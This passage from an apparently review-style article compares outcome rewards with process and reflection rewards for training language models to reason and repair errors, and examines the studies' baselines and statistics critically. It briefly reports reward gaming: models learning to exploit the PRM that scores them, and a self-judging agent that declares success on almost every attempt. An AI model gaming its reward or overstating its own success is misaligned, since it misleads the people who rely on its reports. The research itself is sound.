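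The gains were smaller on agent runs. On AgentProcessBench, the share of cases in which the reasoning model located the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%, and the non-reasoning model's share rose from 42.5% to 45.0%. Fan and colleagues attribute this to a looser link between steps and outcomes. An agent may fail because it never took a necessary action, in which case no single step is clearly wrong.

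They also give a theoretical bound. Let *Z* be the judge's written reasoning, *Y* the true step labels, *D* whether the answer is right, and *R* what the judge can tell before reasoning. If the verdict is wrong with probability *P*ₑ, then

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ \ge\ H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information the reasoning carries about the step labels. The three terms on the right are the initial uncertainty about the outcome, the uncertainty due to wrong verdicts, and the uncertainty that remains once the step labels are known. If half the solutions are right, the judge has no early clue about which, 10% of its verdicts are wrong, and the step labels fully determine the outcome, then the reasoning must carry at least 0.53 bits of information about them.

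The bound doesn't guarantee that a judge can locate an error. It can never exceed one bit, because a right-or-wrong outcome contains no more than that. Identifying the first wrong step among eight, or determining that there is none, can take up to 3.2 bits. A judge could therefore satisfy the bound by knowing only that an error exists somewhere. Something like this happened with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose verdicts kept improving while its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell.

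In a control experiment, Fan and colleagues rewarded the non-reasoning Qwen3-4B for solving problems instead of judging solutions. Its accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 53.3% to 55.8%, but its ProcessBench score fell from 63.8 to 62.8. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines internal representations and reaches a compatible conclusion, that outcome training changes the distribution of final outputs rather than how the model represents arithmetic errors. Rewarding right answers doesn't seem to improve error detection much unless the answer itself is a judgment about errors.

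### When further attempts help

Finding the first error is especially valuable because it rules out everything built on it. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) develops this idea into a theory of models that make successive attempts while keeping the failed ones in context. If each of 30 steps has an 80% chance of being right, only about one attempt in 800 succeeds. Under the theory's assumptions, the number of successive attempts needed grows only polynomially with the number of steps, while the number of independent attempts needed can grow exponentially.

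There are four assumptions:

- From any correct partial solution, the model has at least some minimum chance of writing a correct next step.
- After enough failures caused by the same early error, reflection identifies that error with at least a fixed probability.
- Each time reflection flags a step, the model becomes less likely to write it again.
- The model never resumes from a line of reasoning that it has already rejected.

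The second assumption matters most. If reflection finds errors only in the second half of a solution until it has eliminated all of them, the chance of a correct first step may not improve for 2^(*n*/2) attempts, where *n* is the number of steps. For a 30-step solution, that is about 33,000 attempts.

The theory's link to outcome rewards is idealised. Wolf and colleagues imagine training that adds one attempt at a time, each chosen to make the correct solution as likely as possible given the earlier reflections. If reflection picks out the first wrong step with probability *p*, and otherwise mistakenly flags the last correct one, the best policy lowers a step's logit at each flag by

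$$\eta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At *p* = 0.8, each flag divides the odds that the step is correct by four. At *p* = 0.5, flags carry no information and the best policy ignores them. This calculation shows how an ideal learner would use reflections of a given quality. It does not show that GRPO finds this policy or improves the reflections.

Real models also violate the fourth assumption. Wolf and colleagues found that models often return to a line of reasoning they have already rejected, and that these loops account for many failed traces. An outcome reward corrects this poorly because, when a trace fails, it penalises the correct rejection as much as the return to the error.

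## Do recovery-aware rewards beat checking only the final answer?

In three small studies, models scored roughly 2 to 7 percentage points higher when training rewarded their reasoning as well as their final answers. Only one of the three tested whether the gain came from rewarding repairs. A fourth study held more of the training constant and found no gain in accuracy.

The fourth study, *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compares two ways of rewarding a model for checking and correcting its own answers. The table shows its results beside those of ReasonFlux-PRM, RLERR and Reasoning State Propagation. Scores are percentages.

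| Study and model | Training data | Benchmark | Attempts averaged | Outcome reward only | With process or reflection reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | OpenThoughts traces (for the reward model) | AIME 2024 | 16 runs | 50.2 | 54.6 | +4.4 |
| Same | Same | MATH500 | 16 runs | 89.6 | 94.8 | +5.2 |
| Zou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Same | AIME 2024 | 16 runs | 12.9 | 16.3 | +3.4 |
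| Same | Same | MATH500 | 16 runs | 73.6 | 77.2 | +3.6 |
| Wang and colleagues (RLERR), DeepScaleR-1.5B | 17,000 competition problems | AIME 2024 | 16 per problem | 42 to 44 | Peak near 49 | About +5 to +7 |
| Gan and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 8,000 problems from the same collection | Average of six sets | 16 per problem | 63.0 | 65.4 | +2.4 |
| Ma and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 9,601 problems | Average of seven sets | 1 per problem | 40.3 | 38.2 | −2.1 |
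| Ma and colleagues, Qwen2-7B | 9,601 problems | Average of seven sets | 1 per problem | 44.1 | 44.2 | +0.1 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10,000 problems | Average of seven sets | 1 per problem | 62.4 | 62.0 | −0.4 |

Zou and colleagues' 16 runs are probably repeated tests of one trained model. If so, they reduce the noise in the test but don't show how much the result would change if the training were repeated.

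### Rewarding each attempt and each check

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 3,000 to 4,600 examples in which a model solves a problem, checks its answer and tries again if the check fails. They then trained each model further in two ways. In the outcome version, the whole response earns 1 if the last answer is right and −1 otherwise. In the process version, each answer and each check's verdict separately earns 1 if it is right and −1 otherwise.

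Suppose Ana's model answers 20, rejects that answer, then answers 23 and accepts it.

| Part of the response | Outcome version | Process version |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: 20 | +1 | −1 |
| Check: wrong | +1 | +1 |
| Answer: 23 | +1 | +1 |
| Check: right | +1 | +1 |

The process version compares each part with others that have the same history of rewards. Leaving out a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the advantage of part *a*ₜ is

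$$A(a_t) = R(a_t) - \operatorname{mean}\{R(a') : a' \text{ follows the same sequence of rewards}\}$$

The answer 23 is therefore compared only with other parts that followed a wrong answer and a correct rejection. The answer 20 gets none of the credit for the repair, so making an error on purpose brings no extra reward.

This is the fairest comparison of the four because both versions start from the same fine-tuned model, use the same problems and take their rewards from known answers, with no outside judge. The process reward gives more detailed feedback, yet with Llama the outcome reward did at least as well on all seven tests. With the other two models, the two rewards' averages were within half a point of each other. Differences that small mean little when a model answers each problem once. For example, the outcome version's lead with Qwen2.5-Math-7B depends on three of the 40 AMC problems.

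Both versions also made the model better at correcting its mistakes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B corrected 6.5% of its wrong first answers before this training, 12.2% after training with the process reward, and 13.6% after training with the outcome reward.

The process reward raised the share of correct verdicts from 61.6% to 74.6%, compared with 66.5% for the outcome reward. But the process-trained model caught slightly fewer wrong answers than before training (64.8%, down from 66.8%), while the outcome-trained model caught more (70.1%). The process-trained model's verdicts probably improved because it approved right answers more often, which doesn't correct any wrong ones.

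Ma and colleagues suggest that process rewards may suit weaker models. The Llama result counts against this, since Llama had the lowest average of the three models after fine-tuning and lost the most from the process reward.

### Denser rewards, stronger judges and more computation

Zou and colleagues mixed the outcome reward with the score from their reward model:

$$r_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\,r_{\text{out}} + \beta\,\hat{r}$$

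The ReasonFlux-PRM paper also tested an ordinary PRM in place of ReasonFlux-PRM, which helps separate the possible causes of the gain. ReasonFlux-PRM raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average score on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond by 5.0 points over the outcome reward. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on ordinary solutions, raised it by 2.2 points, nearly half as much. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the gains were 3.8 points from ReasonFlux-PRM and 0.8 from the ordinary PRM.

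The rest of the gain may not come from crediting repairs. ReasonFlux-PRM was trained on GPT-4o's judgments of each step and has no training target for recovery. A model trained with ReasonFlux-PRM receives some of GPT-4o's knowledge of mathematics, which the outcome reward doesn't provide.

The learned score seems to carry useful information. When Zou and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 73.6% to 76.8%. The 73.6% at β = 0.1 was the same as with the outcome reward alone.

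However, the baseline may be weak. Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B without further training and got 55.6% on AIME 2024, which is higher than either of Zou and colleagues' trained versions scored. The two groups probably used different test settings, such as the maximum response length, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But Zou and colleagues' comparison leaves out the model before their training, so it is unclear whether outcome-only training improved it. If that training helped little or did harm, the added reward would look better by comparison.

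RLERR has a similar problem with outside knowledge. In Wang and colleagues' ablation, the reflection reward alone did about as well as the outcome reward alone, although the judge never receives the correct answer. A strong judge such as GPT-4o can apparently substitute for much of the answer key. Combining the rewards may help because it adds a second check on the mathematics. One test would be to have the same judge grade whole traces for correctness, with no instructions about reflection.

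The size of RLERR's gain is also uncertain. The 49% figure is the highest point on a training curve, while the finished model scored 44.2% in the main results, barely above the range where training with a single reward stalled. With 16 attempts at each of 30 problems, random variation between attempts alone gives a standard error of up to 2.3 points, so the highest score among many checkpoints will tend to be several points too high.

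Wang and colleagues have no outcome-only version of their 7-billion-parameter model to compare, but they list AReaL-boba-RL-7B, another model of that size with extensive reinforcement learning. RLERR averages 65.1% over four tests, against 63.5% for AReaL's model, but the lead comes from the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. On the three mathematics tests, AReaL's model averages higher, at 68.6% against 67.8%.

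Denser feedback can help even without extra credit for repairs. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025), an outcome reward provided no learning signal for most groups of sampled answers. A reward based on a checklist of explicit criteria led to better results on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects. An overall rating on a scale was also dense, but it was noisier and less effective, so the quality of the feedback matters as well as the amount.

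Replacing the extra reward with random numbers of the same size tests whether its content matters. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports such a control for agents that fix software. Rewarding only success on the tests gave an average accuracy of 31.0%, and adding a ranking of the agents' behaviour raised it to 33.2%. With random rewards it was 30.9%, and the share of tasks solved in at least one of three tries fell from 45.0% to 42.8%, so the ranking's content mattered. A random control would be a simple addition to the RLERR and ReasonFlux-PRM experiments, although it can't separate credit for repairs from other useful information in the reward.

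Extra computation could also explain the gains. *ProcessThinker* (2026) scores each step by sampling several continuations from it, and reports better results on video reasoning than with an outcome reward alone. The paper acknowledges that the computation needed for the continuations can cancel the savings from using less data. A fair outcome-only baseline would use the same amount of computation, for example by sampling more answers to each question.

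### The same verifier without credit for repairs

Most of these studies lack a control that runs the same verifier without credit for repairs. If accuracy stays the same without that credit, the gain came from something else. Gan and colleagues ran a version of this test.

During training, the model writes eight responses to each problem, and the verifier's step scores replace the ordinary outcome reward only when all eight are wrong. Each step then gets only its own score, not the scores of later steps, so an error gets no credit for its later repair.

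The verifier therefore never scores a trace that ends in the right answer. Ana's repaired trace would earn only the outcome reward. A trace would get credit for the repair only if it corrected the notebook price but then reached a wrong answer through another error, such as computing 50 − 27 = 33, and the other seven responses to the problem also failed.

| Reward | AIME | AMC | GSM8K | MATH500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
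|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.3 | 70.0 | 92.5 | 78.6 | 38.2 | 52.4 | 59.2 |
| Outcome only | 23.3 | 72.3 | 94.2 | 88.2 | 40.2 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 31.1 | 68.3 | 93.8 | 86.8 | 39.8 | 59.8 | 63.3 |
| With Reasoning State Propagation | 38.9 | 72.5 | 92.9 | 88.4 | 39.3 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

The whole gain over the outcome reward comes from AIME. On the other five sets, the model trained with Reasoning State Propagation averages 0.2 points lower than the one trained with the outcome reward. Every method's AIME score also matches a whole number of correct answers out of 90, which would be unlikely if each score averaged 16 attempts per problem. If there were only 90 attempts, the gain is 14 correct answers. Gan and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it is hard to know how much of the gain is luck.

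More feedback on failed problems is not enough by itself. Gan and colleagues tried several other verifiers in the same role, and none beat the outcome reward by more than 0.3 points on average. A PRM trained only on human step labels lowered the average to 59.0%, slightly below the untrained model.

When Gan and colleagues fixed the repair probability at zero, the average fell from 65.4% to 63.2%, almost exactly the outcome-only score. This is the most direct evidence that crediting repairs improves accuracy, but there are good reasons for caution:

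- Other changes did as much damage while leaving repair in place. Accuracy fell to 62.3% when the verifier computed its break and repair probabilities only from its encoding of the solution up to the end of each step, without also using the encoding from just before that step.
- Fixing repair at zero also brings in the bias against long solutions described earlier, and training may have suffered from this instead of from the missing credit.
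- Responses could run to only 4,096 tokens, less than half of what Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME 2024 before its first candidate answer in *First Try Matters*. This limit leaves little room for the long detours that recovery-aware rewards are meant to handle.

A cleaner control would keep the trained verifier unchanged and alter only the scores it passes on. Once validity drops below 0.5, the score could fall further but never rise. With the validity values used earlier, Ana's trace would score 0.98, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 instead of recovering to 0.91 at step 4. Traces in which the verifier finds no error would keep their original scores, so the change wouldn't penalise length. Any difference in accuracy would come from the credit given after an error.

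The comparison should also use final accuracy instead of the improvement from first answer to last. Lin and colleagues point out that choosing models by that improvement favours those with worse first answers.

In related work, *Reflect-R1* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about long videos. Removing the reward's penalty for overturning correct answers lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 61.3%. The penalty discourages bad corrections, so this result provides little evidence about whether crediting good ones helps. *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models* (2026) reports 73% accuracy both with an outcome-only score and with a fuller one that includes reflection. That experiment involved no training and only 100 questions, with a margin of error of nearly 9 points, so it can't rule out a useful effect.

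### Training on failed branches

*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains, but against a different baseline. The study trained small models on puzzles where a program can check every move. As the model explores, the program marks the branches that fail, and each failure becomes a training example showing which earlier point to return to. At test time, when the model backtracks, the software deletes the failed branch from the context and can insert a short note on why it failed.

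In the hardest test of recovery, the model has to find a route to a goal through a hidden graph. It receives only the moves available from its current position, so a reasonable move may lead to a dead end several steps later. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Model | Trained on clean solutions | Trained on failed branches too | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
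| Hidden graph | Qwen3-0.6B | 3.8 | 76.5 | +72.7 |
| 4×4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | Qwen3-4B | 65 | 82 | +17 |
| 4×4 Sudoku, expert | Qwen3-4B | 48 | 66 | +18 |
| Blocksworld (planning how to stack blocks) | Qwen3-4B | 29.4 | 50.4 | +21.0 |

The baseline model imitates solutions that contain no wrong turns, so it hasn't learned what to do at a dead end. Its very low score on the hidden graph, where it has to explore, is unsurprising. The result is good evidence that imitating clean solutions doesn't teach recovery, but it doesn't show that a model learns more from failed branches than from an outcome reward. To test that, Beresnev and colleagues would need a model with the same backtracking action and exploration budget, rewarded only for reaching the goal.

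Results on the other tasks suggest that recovery explains only part of the gain. In Blocksworld, the new model solved nearly 700 tasks that the baseline didn't, and backtracking helped with just over 11% of them. Most of the improvement seems to come from choosing better moves in the first place. On mixed Sudoku, a fresh model fine-tuned once on all the collected data solved 69% to 74% of puzzles, compared with 81% to 82% for models that alternated between exploring and training. The data alone added 4 to 9 points, and the repeated rounds added the rest.

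Better backtracking also didn't always help the model solve more puzzles. Training on the failed branches for three passes instead of one made it better at choosing where to backtrack to, but usually lowered the share of Sudoku puzzles it solved.

### When nobody can check the answer

Outcome rewards need a checkable answer, so a reward for reflection could be most valuable where there isn't one, though the evidence for this is limited. *Closing the Reflection Gap* (2026) describes training an agent with a bonus for accurately judging its own success, then continuing the training with the agent's own judgments in place of outcome rewards.

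Accuracy rose from 67.1% to 69.9% in this second phase. A comparison model trained without the bonus improved only from 68.3% to 68.8%. It soon declared success on almost every attempt, so its rewards were nearly all the same and gave it little to learn from.

An agent that assesses itself accurately can therefore keep training for a while without known answers. But this agent had learned to assess itself on tasks with known outcomes. Tasks such as writing a poem or a policy memo may have no known outcomes to learn from, and the agent's judgments could drift if nobody corrects them. OPERA shows a small gain on creative writing, which is closer to that case, though it still relies on a reference response for each training prompt.

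### What the large laboratories say

The large laboratories tend to favour outcome rewards in their public statements. DeepSeek, which rewarded only the answer and its format in the training described earlier, listed PRMs in its January 2025 report among the approaches that hadn't worked well. Its reasons were that steps are hard to define in general reasoning, that judging whether each one is right is difficult, and that a model in training learns to exploit the PRM that scores it.

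Google has described a similar approach for Gemini. According to AI Engineer's (2025) notes on a talk by Jack Rae, who works on Gemini's reasoning, rewards for solving tasks shape how the model uses its thinking time, and developers don't need to prescribe every intermediate step. This doesn't rule out some use of process rewards.

OpenAI's practice is less clear. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the company is believed to use PRMs alongside outcome rewards. The book infers this from OpenAI's published research and OpenAI's description of the o1 model, and notes that the full training recipe is secret. *Scaling "Thinking"*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Rae, mentions that OpenAI has also argued against applying reinforcement learning pressure directly to a model's written reasoning. Using a PRM only to choose among finished answers avoids that pressure.

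The laboratories also work with much larger models, such as DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters, than the ones in these experiments, which have between 0.6 and 8 billion. The strongest models that von Recum and colleagues tested already recovered from nearly all planted errors on problems they could solve, which leaves less room for a repair reward to improve them. RLERR and ReasonFlux-PRM use GPT-4o to judge much weaker models, but a company training a leading model may have no stronger model to use as a judge.
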